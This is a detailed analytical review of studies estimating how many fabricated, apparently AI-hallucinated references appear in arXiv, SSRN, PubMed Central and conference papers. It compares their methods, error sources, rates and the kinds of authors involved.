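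Databases also need time to add new works. A paper from August 2025 may cite an article from July that the databases did not hold yet. For their data on arXiv authors, Zhao and colleagues used a copy of Semantic Scholar from early September 2025. If they used the same copy to search for titles, the newest works had only weeks to be added, though the later Google Scholar search would have found many of them. This delay can't explain how the rise began, because works cited in mid-2024 had about a year to be added. It could inflate the figures for the last few months, which strongly influence the projection.

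The rule that accepts a title with three mentions in Google Scholar has a similar bias. A hard-to-find work first cited in 2021 has had four years to collect three mentions, while one first cited in August 2025 has had a few months. But the unmatched share was fairly steady between 2020 and 2022, when it should already have been rising if this bias had a large effect.

New journals that the databases cover badly are less of a worry, because the regression's venue constants absorb most of their effect.

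Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers, are harder to rule out. Badalova and Mayr note that an audit in *The Lancet* lists them as a possible cause of fabricated references. If mills expanded for reasons unrelated to AI, their invented references would inflate the estimate. But if a mill writes its papers with a language model, any references the model invents are hallucinated and belong in the estimate. Mills would also have had to expand in physics, law and medicine at about the same time to explain a rise in all four collections.

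### Other search rules and a narrower SSRN sample

Zhao and colleagues repeated their estimate with three other combinations of limits. They first accepted titles after two Google Scholar mentions instead of three, then allowed a relative indel distance of 0.15 instead of 0.1, and then made both changes together. The excess rate rose in every collection under all three combinations.

All three combinations make it easier for a reference to pass. They show that the rise doesn't depend on the search being strict, which was more important to establish because an overly strict search would flag many real works. They can't be used to estimate how many more fakes a stricter search would have caught.

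SSRN has recently taken in many papers from outside the social sciences, which the team attributes to partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*. To check whether these papers caused the rise, the team kept only papers whose main topic OpenAlex classes as social science. The rise remained, so the papers from other fields did not cause it. This check does not address the shortage of SSRN references in August 2025, because social-science manuscripts without a reference list in Crossref are missing from the narrower sample too.

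### The check by hand

Zhao and colleagues also compared p, the estimated chance that an unmatched reference is hallucinated, with human judgement. They drew 100 unmatched references at random from each of the four collections, all from the third quarter of 2025. Five graduate and three undergraduate students searched the internet for the cited works without using any tool based on a language model. In every collection, p fell inside the 95% confidence interval around the students' result.

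With only 100 references, that interval is wide. Zhao and colleagues use the Wilson score interval, as İlter does. For a share p̂ in a sample of n, its limits are:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the students had judged 65 of the 100 works to be nonexistent, the interval would run from about 55% to 74%, and an estimate anywhere in that range would pass. In a collection with 10,000 unmatched references, the number of hallucinated ones could then be anywhere from 5,500 to 7,400. The audit is good evidence against a large error, such as most of the supposed fakes being real, but it can't detect a 10% error in the count.

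The students checked whether each cited work exists, while p covers only references that language models invented. People garbled and made up references before ChatGPT, so the students should have found slightly more nonexistent works than p predicts, though the sample was probably too small to show the difference. A second audit, of unmatched references from 2021, would show how many cite nonexistent works and how many cite real works that the search missed.

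Nor could the students discover fakes that the search had accepted, because they saw only unmatched references. Their work is a test for overcounting.

### Is the total too low or too high?

Zhao and colleagues call their total conservative, but the known sources of error do not all point that way.

| Source of error | Effect on the total | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient title matching and the three-mention rule | Too low | Unknown |
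| Rarely cited venues left out of PubMed Central (PMC) | Too low | Probably small |
| References without titles left out of the search | Too low, or no effect | Up to 22% |
| Preprint and published version both counted | Too high | About 1% for bioRxiv |
| Projection for September to December | Either | Over a third of the total depends on it |

References without titles make up 18.2% of the dataset, and their effect on the estimate depends on whether the monthly totals include them. Zhao and colleagues describe multiplying the excess rate by "the total number of references in that month". If that number includes untitled references, the estimate already allows for fakes among them at the same rate as among the others. If it leaves them out, and they do contain fakes at that rate, including them would raise the estimate by 22%.

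The venue filter in PMC would remove many fakes if language models usually invented the journal as well as the article, but older models seem to have rarely done so. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Walters and Wilder, who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for references on 42 topics. Every fabricated reference combined a real journal with a nonexistent article.

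The total also leaves out fabricated references with real titles. Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, since they searched specifically for wrong authors. İlter found a reference to a real paper called Self-Refine with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. If the extra words come at the end, Zhao and colleagues' loose rule would accept it. A count of all references that language models had corrupted could therefore be much higher than 146,932.

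Counting bioRxiv preprints again when they appear in PMC adds little to the total. Of the bioRxiv preprints in the study, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 2,241 of these (24%) had a published version in the part of PMC that the team used. Since bioRxiv makes up so little of the total, the overlap would add about 1% even if every invented reference survived publication. Judging from the method, the total appears to include both copies, but Zhao and colleagues do not report this. The bioRxiv figures do not show how many arXiv and SSRN papers reappear in PMC.

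The projection could cause a larger error. If the fitted curves assumed growth of 10% a month, as in the earlier illustration, and growth had stopped in August, the annual total would be roughly 10% too high. However, the *Lancet* audit found a higher rate in the first weeks of 2026 than in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). That makes a sudden halt in the autumn unlikely, but it doesn't confirm the exact curve.

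In the first version of the paper, İlter called the 17.0% a lower bound because some of the unclassified references were probably phantoms too. This allowed for fakes that the program might have missed but not for real works it had wrongly flagged, and nearly all the flagged references turned out to be real. Zhao and colleagues have a better case for calling their estimate a lower bound, because subtracting the old rate removes most of the wrongly flagged works. For January to August 2025, "conservative" seems fair, though nobody has measured how many fakes the lenient rules let through. For the whole year, 146,932 is a reasonable central estimate rather than a strict minimum.

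### Timing as evidence of cause

Denny and colleagues object that estimates of this kind are "not directly attributable to hallucinations" without very careful manual checks. That is correct for any particular reference. But even a list of confirmed fakes would not fully establish whether language models caused the overall increase, because one cannot tell from a nonexistent title who or what invented it.

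Language models can invent citations. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and every model invented some, at rates from 14% to 95%.

The timing also partly supports a link to language models. Retraction Watch reports that the *Lancet* audit, which checked references differently, also found the sharpest increase in mid-2024. Russinovich and colleagues found increases after ChatGPT's release in several of the conferences they audited. But the steep rise came about 18 months after the release, so timing alone is weak evidence. People adopted the tools gradually, which makes a delay plausible, but any other change in scholarly publishing around 2024 would fit the dates equally well. Xu and colleagues say that their data cannot establish the cause.

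They suggest that the jump in their 2025 figures came from AI agents that write whole sections of a paper with little supervision. This may be part of the story, but Zhao and colleagues' rise began a year earlier. (Conference papers appear months after their authors submit them, which may be why the increase shows up later in Xu and colleagues' data.)

### Comparing invented references with AI writing

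If language models are the cause, invented references should be most common where researchers use the models most. Zhao and colleagues tested this on arXiv by estimating how much AI-assisted writing each subfield contains, using two methods based on the wording of abstracts.

Pangram is a commercial AI-text detector. It divides a text into overlapping windows and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for AI assistance. The team ran it on a random tenth of arXiv abstracts, leaving out very short ones, and got scores for 127,182 abstracts from 2020 to 2025. If an abstract had several windows, they averaged the scores, weighted by word count. For example, a window of 150 words with a score of 0.8 and one of 50 words with a score of 0 would give the paper a score of 0.6.

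The other method comes from *Mapping the increasing use of LLMs in scientific papers*, by Liang and colleagues (2024). It treats a body of text as a mixture of human writing and writing that a language model has modified, and it looks for the mixture that best fits the words:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) · P(xᵢ) + α · Q(xᵢ)]

- P(xᵢ) is the probability of text xᵢ if a human wrote it. The team used word patterns from arXiv papers of January to October 2022.
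- Q(xᵢ) is its probability if a language model modified it. The patterns came from GPT-3.5 rewriting the same abstracts.
- α is the fraction of modified text. The method picks the α that makes L, the log-likelihood, as large as possible.

The real calculation combines many words, but one is enough to show the idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that "delve" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 3% of the abstracts in some subfield, then α, the share of abstracts that were rewritten, is 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

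Some human writing resembles a language model's, more so in some fields than in others, so the team adjusted each subfield's scores by subtracting its average from before December 2022. They then compared the adjusted scores with the subfields' rates of hallucinated references. The correlation was 0.441 with Pangram and 0.363 with the Liang method, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.001 for both).

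The correlations are moderate, however. Squaring them gives the share of the variation between subfields that is associated with AI writing, which is 19% for Pangram and 13% for the Liang method. Poor measurement probably accounts for some of the rest. An author may polish an abstract with a chatbot and collect the references by hand, or do the reverse. The Liang method is also based on patterns in text from GPT-3.5, while authors in 2025 had newer models that write differently.

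AI writing may also be getting harder to detect. In *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori looked for paragraphs that conflict with a paper's abstract. Papers with such paragraphs became more common, but the share of them that they attributed to AI fell from 86% in 2023 to 76% in 2024. One explanation they offer is that AI text has become harder to tell from human writing. Random errors in the scores usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between AI writing and invented references could be higher than 0.441.

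The same pattern holds for individual papers. With both methods, arXiv papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have higher rates of hallucinated references. This comparison is more informative because it connects the writing and the references within the same manuscript.

The link is still a correlation, so it could have other explanations. Authors who write English as a second language may use a chatbot to improve their prose and may also cite more works that the databases lack. Their papers would then have high AI scores and many unmatched references even if no model had invented any. Subtracting the old unmatched rate corrects for this at the subfield level if the same kinds of author were citing the same kinds of work before 2022. The manual audit is also evidence against this explanation, because the students found about as many nonexistent works as the method predicted.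 Authors in a hurry might also both use chatbots and copy references carelessly. But language models are a much simpler explanation, because carelessness could account for the whole rise only if it had increased sharply from 2024, mainly in the fields that were adopting AI, without AI contributing to it.

None of this shows where a particular reference came from. Badalova and Mayr point out that detectors such as Pangram do not check whether a reference exists, and a high score for an abstract does not prove how its author compiled the reference list. Two untraceable references from Xu and colleagues' audit illustrate the difficulty. A 2022 paper at the USENIX Security conference cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. A 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, cites "Adaptive watermarking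 for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which the team couldn't find anywhere. ChatGPT did not exist when the USENIX paper came out, so something else produced the Heimdallr entry. Because of its generic author names, the watermarking entry looks like a language model wrote it, but only the NeurIPS authors' drafts or chat history could prove that.

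## How the estimate compares with other counts

As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have published the study, and no other team appears to have repeated it. On 13 November, the commentary site preLights still presented the paper by Zhao and colleagues as a preprint. The team had posted a second copy on Research Square, another preprint server, on 7 June. Denny and colleagues list the two postings as separate references, so a reader could easily mistake them for two studies.

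To repeat the study, another team would have to search for the same references under the same rules, or apply those rules to newer papers. A repeat can overturn a result, as İlter's corrected audit of survey papers did.

Several teams using other methods have also found a rise in nonexistent references. Their agreement is good evidence for the rise, because methods this different are unlikely to share the same fault. It can't confirm the figure of 146,932, because nobody else has counted the same thing in the same papers. Badalova and Mayr compare the study's design with that of its closest counterpart, an audit in *The Lancet*, but they don't rerun either study.

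### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, led the audit that the *Lancet* published on 7 May 2026. Zhao's team posted its own audit a day later, so neither group could have adjusted its work to the other's published result. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) defines a fabricated reference as one whose title belongs to no existing publication. Zhao's team uses the same definition but a different search method.

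This count covers only references with a PMID, the number that PubMed gives to each article it indexes. The team took 2,471,758 papers that entered the open-access part of PubMed Central (PMC) between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PMID.

Their program fetched the article record for each PMID and compared it with the reference printed in the citing paper. Suppose a paper cites the invented article on single-session interventions from earlier sections, but gives the PMID of a real article about asthma. The program would flag the reference because the titles disagree. Further filters then removed parsing errors, and a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that merely shortened or garbled a real title. The program searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref,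 OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a work as fabricated if none of them held it, and recorded an ordinary reference error if the work turned up under another identifier.

Topaz told a Chinese business newspaper that false alarms were the hardest technical problem (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). Even a system that wrongly flagged only one genuine reference in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms from 97.1 million references, more than twice the total number of fakes the team reported.

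Three reviewers independently judged 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%. If that holds for the whole set, about 360 of the references reported as fake are not fabricated. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately. The test did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches, so the share it misses is unknown. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacks "considerable details about the methods".

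Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's report transposes the digits as 4,406.) They state the rate in two ways that are easy to confuse.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

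The share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The number of fabricated references per paper rose faster, because affected papers also came to contain more of them on average. The often-quoted "12-fold" increase is in fabricated references, not affected papers.

The same confusion affects a comparison of review articles with other papers. 林 gives 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, but these figures almost certainly count affected papers instead. The overall rate of affected papers is 11.4 per 10,000, which lies between the two figures. The overall rate of fabricated references is 16.4 per 10,000 papers (4,046 in 2.47 million), which would fit the two figures only if nearly every paper were a review.

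Topaz says the steep rise began in mid-2024 partly because of publishing delays. Language models spread from late 2022 through 2023, and a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Delays can explain only a small part of the timing, because even a 200-day delay would put the first AI-assisted papers in mid-2023. arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal, also shows the same steep rise from 2024. A later change in how researchers used language models fits the timing in both collections better. Topaz says the audit did not establish a cause.

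### A gap of roughly thirtyfold

Both teams examined PMC, yet their rates are far apart. Zhao and colleagues sampled 374,807 PMC papers with 19,245,787 references, or 51.3 per paper. Multiplying by their excess rate for August 2025 gives the number of hallucinated references per paper:

51.3 × 0.27% ≈ 0.139, or about 1,390 per 10,000 papers

The *Lancet* figure for the last quarter of 2025 is 51.3 per 10,000 papers. (That it matches the number of references per paper is a coincidence.) Dividing one by the other gives:

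1,390 / 51.3 ≈ 27

The true gap is probably a little wider, because the *Lancet* rate was still rising and so would have been lower in August than in the last quarter.

The most likely reason is the restriction to references with a PMID. PubMed gives these numbers only to articles it indexes, so an invented article can enter the audit only with a number that belongs to another article. A language model may have made up a number that happens to be in use, or a publisher's software may have linked the reference to the wrong article. Invented references without a PMID were among the 23% that the team never checked.

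This explanation is an inference, and neither team appears to have commented on the gap. A reader suggested much the same explanation in a comment on Retraction Watch's report, arguing that publishers and PMC add most PMIDs, so the audit's total is "almost certainly a massive undercount". The reader had searched reference lists for entries crediting both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", two common placeholder names, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One, a 2025 materials-science paper, had at least nine apparently invented references, each with a DOI that did not resolve. The audit could not have found them because the journal is not in PubMed.

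The excluded references could plausibly hold enough fakes to close the gap, but only if invented works were heavily concentrated among them, because leaving out a random 23% of references would lower the count by only 23%. The *Lancet* papers have about 11.5 excluded references each, or 115,000 per 10,000 papers. About 1,340 of these, or 1.2%, would need to be invented. That rate is high but believable, and it is below the 1.91% that Zhao's team report for all SSRN references. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports that PubMed does not index. Someone could test the explanation directly by drawing a few thousand excluded references from 2025 papers and searching for their titles.

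The two teams also treat badly garbled titles differently. Topaz and colleagues class a reference listed as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as an error, because they take it to mean a real article with a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. Zhao's matching rules would reject that pair of titles, so the reference would probably stay unmatched. Human slips of this kind are also in the baseline, so they cancel out. But if language models have made such slips more common, Zhao's study counts the increase as hallucination, while Topaz's counts it as ordinary error.

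The check by hand makes it unlikely that the PMC estimate is far too high. In each collection, students searched for 100 unmatched references and judged between 40% and 90% of the works to be nonexistent. If only one in 27 of the estimated fakes were actually fake, the students should have found a handful at most, apart from works that people had invented or garbled without AI. The gap is therefore probably due more to fakes the *Lancet* audit missed than to false alarms in the larger study, though an overestimate by a factor of, say, 1.5 could still be part of it.

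### The *Nature* sample

Naddaf and Quill report a third count, which *Nature*'s news team made with the company Grounded AI. It does not depend on PMIDs, and it covers more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including book chapters and conference papers. Grounded AI drew the publications at random from Crossref and Europe PMC, a European archive of biomedical papers, taking equal numbers each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley.

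Grounded AI's software looked for each cited work and gave every publication a risk score. The score depended on how many references had serious faults and how closely those faults resembled the ones language models make. To learn what such faults look like, the company had used two AI models to write 20,000 artificial papers. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references were genuine in 22 publications, and the other 13 publications remained unclear.

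The reporters then extrapolated to all of 2025's roughly 7 million scholarly publications. If 65 in 4,000 are affected, or about 1.6%, the total is more than 110,000. Sampling error alone makes this uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.3% to 2.1%, or about 89,000 to 145,000 publications.

A larger uncertainty comes from the publications that nobody checked. The software found a few hundred more with some risk of hallucinated references. A paper's score rises with its number of bad references, so a paper with only one would tend to rank below the top 100. The *Lancet* audit found only 1.4 per affected paper on average, so the 65 confirmed cases are a minimum for the sample. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science also expects a higher rate elsewhere, because the five publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones. The sample gives Sage as much weight as Elsevier,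 but this probably matters little because the reporters saw no clear difference between publishers.

The *Nature* rate is about seven times the *Lancet* rate for 2025, which was one paper in 458, or 0.22%. The two samples differ in subject as well as method, but one would expect a higher *Nature* rate if the PMID rule misses most invented references.

The *Nature* sample gives less support to the estimate by Zhao's team. Their PMC rate for August 2025 implies 0.139 hallucinated references per paper. If affected papers have an average of 1.4 each, about 10% of papers would be affected, compared with 1.6% in the *Nature* sample. The difference would be smaller if invented references were more concentrated in a few papers, and August's rate was also above the average for the year up to then. Still, for the *Nature* sample to reach 10%, or about 400 affected publications, nearly all of the few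 hundred unchecked ones would have to include an invented work. That is possible, and checking them by hand could settle it.

### Audits of computer-science papers

Computer scientists have audited their own conferences more closely than researchers in any other field have audited theirs. These audits are much smaller than the study that produced the estimate, and in most of them people looked at every reference or paper that the software flagged.

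*HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Of the 741,656 references in these papers, Sakai's team considered only those that mention arXiv or one of the field's own venues, for which good databases exist. Software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers went through the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each. They found 20 affected papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025, the share was 3.70%.

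The hand check found that nine in ten flagged papers had no invented reference among the flagged ones. The share with an invented reference was 5% for papers with one flagged reference and 77% for papers with four or more. Without the hand check, a count based on the software alone would have been about ten times too high.

At the AI and security conferences that Xu and colleagues audited, the affected share rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. That 81% increase is much smaller than the ninefold increase at the linguistics conferences, largely because the starting levels differ. An audit that picks up many old human errors starts from a higher level, so the same number of new fakes produces a smaller percentage increase. It is fairer to compare percentage points. The share rose by 2.3 points at the linguistics conferences and by 0.7 points in Xu and colleagues' audit.

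Russinovich and colleagues audited accepted papers from USENIX Security and three large AI conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They report that in 2025 about one paper in 20 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Xu and colleagues audited eight venues, including NeurIPS and USENIX Security, and found that only one paper in 62 had even one invalid reference.

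Definitions probably explain a good part of this difference, because Russinovich and colleagues also count false author lists, while Xu's software compares only titles. A title search alone would have missed more than half of the fakes that Denny and colleagues confirmed.

False alarms may explain some of the rest. Russinovich and colleagues used their own program, RefChecker, which runs an automated web search for references it cannot resolve. When Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker, it caught 32 of 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of 71 sound ones. Their test covered many kinds of fault, including bad DOIs and wrong venues, while the conference audit ignores ordinary errors such as a wrong year. The audit's false-alarm rate should therefore be much lower, but the test is still a reason to treat "one in 20" as less certain than a count that people have confirmed.

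These two audits also allow a rough check on the arXiv estimate, since many AI researchers post their conference papers on arXiv. An arXiv paper has about 31 references on average, so the excess rate of 0.39% in August 2025 is about 0.12 hallucinated references per paper. If one conference paper in 20 has at least two, the average is at least 0.10, which is close to the arXiv figure. The figures from Xu and colleagues point to an average nearer 0.02, even before subtracting the older errors.

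That sixfold difference is harder to explain, because both teams search by title and allow small misspellings. Papers at a 2025 conference were written months earlier, when the excess was lower, and authors may take more care with a paper for a selective conference than with an ordinary preprint. Xu's software also searches the general web, where an invented title may turn up in a paper that cites it. The arXiv estimate may still be too high. Running both searches on the same few thousand papers would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

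In a smaller study, Denny's team confirmed 30 fake references among the 113,588 in 5,225 computing-education papers published since 2021. The fakes were in 14 papers, and one paper from a British and Irish conference contained seven.

At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main meeting, confirmed fake citations rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. All 17 were in seven papers, 2.3% of that year's papers, so a few careless authors could change the result a good deal.

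Naddaf and Quill also mention an analysis of four other computer-science conferences in 2025, in which researchers estimated that 2% to 6% of papers had references with reworded titles or references to works they could not trace. Reworded titles may belong to real works, so the 6% figure is not a rate of nonexistent references.

### Which figures can be compared

| Audit | Unit counted | References excluded | Checking by hand | Result |
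|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | References, as an estimated excess | No title; non-academic; rarely cited venues in PMC | 100 unmatched references per collection | 146,932 in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | References and papers | No PMID (23%) | 500 entries | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers; 0.22% of papers in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications | No category reported | The 100 most suspicious publications | 65 confirmed; over 110,000 by extrapolation |
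| *HalluCitation Matters* | Papers | No mention of arXiv or the field's venues | All 2,950 flagged papers, up to the first fake | 295 papers; 2.59% in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | References and papers | No category reported | All 2,530 flagged references | 739 references in 604 papers; 1.61% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Papers with two or more | Works unlike academic papers | Automated web search of unresolved cases | About 5% at two conferences in 2025 |
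| Denny and colleagues | References and papers | Unmatched works from outside the field (64%) | All 464 candidates | 30 references in 14 papers; 2.3% at one meeting in 2026 |

The two largest totals cannot be used to check each other without a conversion like the one above, because they measure different things. The 146,932 are references in four collections, while the 110,000 are publications across all of scholarship. One publication can contain several invented references, and most of the 7 million publications of 2025 are outside the four collections.

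The most comparable figures are the 2.59% at the linguistics conferences and the 1.61% at the AI and security conferences. Both are shares of 2025 papers with at least one bad reference, and people confirmed the findings. The rates for the *Nature* sample and the *Lancet* audit can also be compared with them as shares of papers, but the *Lancet* team excluded the references most likely to be invented. The 5% from Russinovich and colleagues isn't directly comparable because it leaves out papers with only one fake reference and includes false author lists.

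Comparing years within one of these audits is safer than comparing one audit with another, because a team tends to miss roughly the same things each year. Every audit that reports several years found more affected papers or references in 2025 than before. Their estimates of how common invented references have become differ by a factor of six or more, and the published figures are not enough to determine which is most accurate.

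## Which papers contain invented references and whom they credit

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the rise in unmatched references is spread across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few that a chatbot wrote almost entirely. They grouped papers by the share of references that went unmatched and looked at how the size of each group changed as language models came into use. The proportion of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, rose by 3.6 percentage points in arXiv and 1.4 points in PubMed Central (PMC). The proportion with half or more of their references unmatched barely changed, except in SSRN, where it rose by 2.0 points.

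The team present this as evidence against the common view that hallucinated citations come from a few careless people. For arXiv and PMC, it does make one version of that view unlikely, that a few wholly machine-written papers account for most of the rise. But 1.4% of papers is still a small minority, and the fakes may be more concentrated than "many papers" suggests.

### How many fakes an affected paper contains

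A PMC paper has 51.3 references on average. The excess rate was 0.27% in August 2025 and lower earlier in the year, so suppose it averaged 0.2%:

51.3 × 0.2% ≈ 0.10 invented references per paper

If each affected paper had exactly one, about 10% of papers would be affected. The observed rise was 1.4 points, which implies several in each:

0.10 / 0.014 ≈ 7 invented references per newly affected paper

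An average of seven is probably too high. The division leaves out papers with between 10% and half of their references unmatched, and some of those must belong in it, because seven unmatched references in a list of 51 is 14%. It also misses papers that would have had an unmatched reference anyway, since adding invented references to such a paper doesn't change the number of papers affected. The excess rate for PMC may also be somewhat too high. Still, these errors would have to be very large to bring the average down to one. The same calculation for arXiv, with 31 references per paper and August's rate of 0.39%, gives about three.

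Audits that looked for individual fake citations have found fewer per paper. One, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Of those papers, 49 had only one or two.

| Audit | Affected papers | Bad references | Average per affected paper | Most reported in one paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 604 | 739 | 1.2 | 9 |
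| Topaz and colleagues | 2,810 | 4,046 | 1.4 | 18 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 53 | 100 | 1.9 | 13 |
| Denny and colleagues | 14 | 30 | 2.1 | 7 |
| İlter | 4 | 13 | 3.3 | 7 |

The two lowest averages reflect which references and papers the studies included. Topaz's team checked only references with a PMID, so a paper with five invented references, one of which has a PMID, counts as having one. Xu's team included papers from before ChatGPT, and the human errors in those probably tend to occur one to a paper. Xu's team suggests that papers with several invalid references are more likely to involve AI, because a language model can produce many fakes in reply to one request.

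An average of several fakes per paper would also bring the PMC estimate closer to the *Nature* sample, in which reporters confirmed that 1.6% of papers were affected. The rise of 1.4 points in PMC is close to that figure, so the share of affected papers may be roughly the same in both, although the *Nature* figure is a minimum.

Counting by paper can also hide authors who produce many affected papers. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota that publishes health news, describes such a case from the *Lancet* audit in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The same two people were core coauthors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, and those papers had 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. That is fewer than two per paper on average, so each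 paper would look only lightly affected. Topaz's team saw signs of a paper mill. A proper test of the "few bad apples" view would need a count of affected papers per author, which Zhao and colleagues do not report.

SSRN fits their description least well. An SSRN paper has about 64 references, so at the August excess rate of 1.91% it would contain 1.2 invented ones on average. In the heavily affected papers, at least half the references are unmatched, which means at least 32 per paper if their lists are of normal length. The share of such papers rose by 2.0 percentage points, which would then add at least 0.64 unmatched references per paper across SSRN, or about half of the excess. These papers would account for less of the excess if their lists are short, because two or three failed searches would be enough to reach 50%. Some of them may also have badly recorded reference lists, which would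 leave many real works unmatched.

### Fields, types of paper and team size

Zhao and colleagues compare seven broad fields, taking each from a single collection: social science from SSRN; computer science, mathematics and physics from arXiv; and medicine, biology and environmental science from PMC. Comparing economics with physics is therefore partly a comparison of SSRN with arXiv. Social science has by far the highest rate of invented references, but that rate depends on the SSRN reference lists, which are scarce in August 2025 for unknown reasons. The field labels are also broader than they sound, since biology includes chemistry and medicine includes psychology.

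Comparisons within one collection are safer. In arXiv, subfields with more AI-assisted writing have more invented references. Mathematics should therefore have few, since Liang (2025) estimated that language models had modified at most 9% of the text in that field. But title searches are least reliable for heavily mathematical papers, so its rate of invented references is harder to trust.

Closely related fields may hardly differ. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 1.08% of papers at AI conferences and 1.01% at security conferences had an invalid reference. The highest share, 2.56%, was at NDSS, a security conference, so the share varied more between conferences than between the two fields.

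In the *Lancet* audit, review articles were 57% more likely than other biomedical papers to contain invented references. Topaz told 林 that reviews have longer reference lists, in which fakes are easier to miss, and that researchers turn to AI most often to summarise a large literature. Longer lists could produce a difference of this size without any extra use of AI, because each additional reference is another chance for a fake. Comparing the rate of fakes per reference would separate the two explanations.

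Papers by one author or a small team have markedly higher rates of invented references than papers by large teams, even after Zhao and colleagues divide each rate by the average for its collection. Coauthors may catch one another's invented references, but a large team could have a lower rate even if nobody checked. If one of six authors gets references from a chatbot, the other five still contribute real ones, whereas a single author who does so may fill the whole list that way.

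### The authors of affected papers

To find out who writes the affected papers, the team paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with a random paper from the same month and research area that had none. They then counted the earlier publications of each paper's last author, who is usually the senior researcher in laboratory sciences. To allow for real works that the search missed, they used p, the estimated chance that an unmatched reference is hallucinated, in the comparison.

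In arXiv, last authors who cited hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those in the comparison group, and in SSRN 73.2% fewer. The gap was much smaller when the team counted only papers from 2025. Their output relative to the comparison group's rose by a factor of 1.9 in arXiv, from 38% to about 72%, and by a factor of 3.1 in SSRN, from 27% to about 83%.

The team's sampling method could exaggerate the gap. They sampled papers, so a researcher who posted ten papers in a month was ten times as likely to enter the comparison group as one who posted a single paper. To check this, they drew a new comparison group whose last authors had published as many papers in the year of the citing paper as those in the other group. The earlier gap remained. This check is useful for the years before 2023 but can't confirm that the gap closed, because for papers from 2025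 it makes the two groups' 2025 output equal.

Team size could also explain the gap, and matching by month and research area doesn't remove its effect. The last author on a ten-person paper is often a laboratory head with many publications, while a single author may be a doctoral student. Small teams have more invented references, so the last authors on papers with such references would look less experienced even if experience made no difference. The researchers found a similar gap when they used the most published author on each paper instead, but a large team is also more likely to include a prolific author. Comparing only papers with the same number of authors would show whether team size explains the gap.

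The closing gap is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues connect it to language models, which they think have made it much easier for these researchers to produce papers. But the first count covers a whole career up to 2023, and the second covers one year. A professor might have published two papers a year for 20 years before 2023, and a student two in total. If each publishes two in 2025, the gap falls from 95% to zero, though neither has worked any faster. Comparing people who published their first papers in the same year would show whether researchers with affected papers had sped up.

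Liang independently found more AI-modified text in papers whose first authors post preprints often. This lends some support to the team's interpretation because it fits a group of researchers with short publication records and high current output, although it concerns writing rather than references. The finding that less established authors cite more invented works seems reasonably secure, but the evidence that language models helped them catch up is much weaker.

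### Real scholars credited with invented work

Invented references often credit real people. The most heavily affected paper that Topaz's team describe is a 2025 article on ways of joining the ureters to the bowel. According to CIDRAP, 60% of its 30 checked references were invented, and all of the invented ones named real urologists. Denny and colleagues found a reference to a nonexistent paper, "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", credited to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, who co-wrote their audit.

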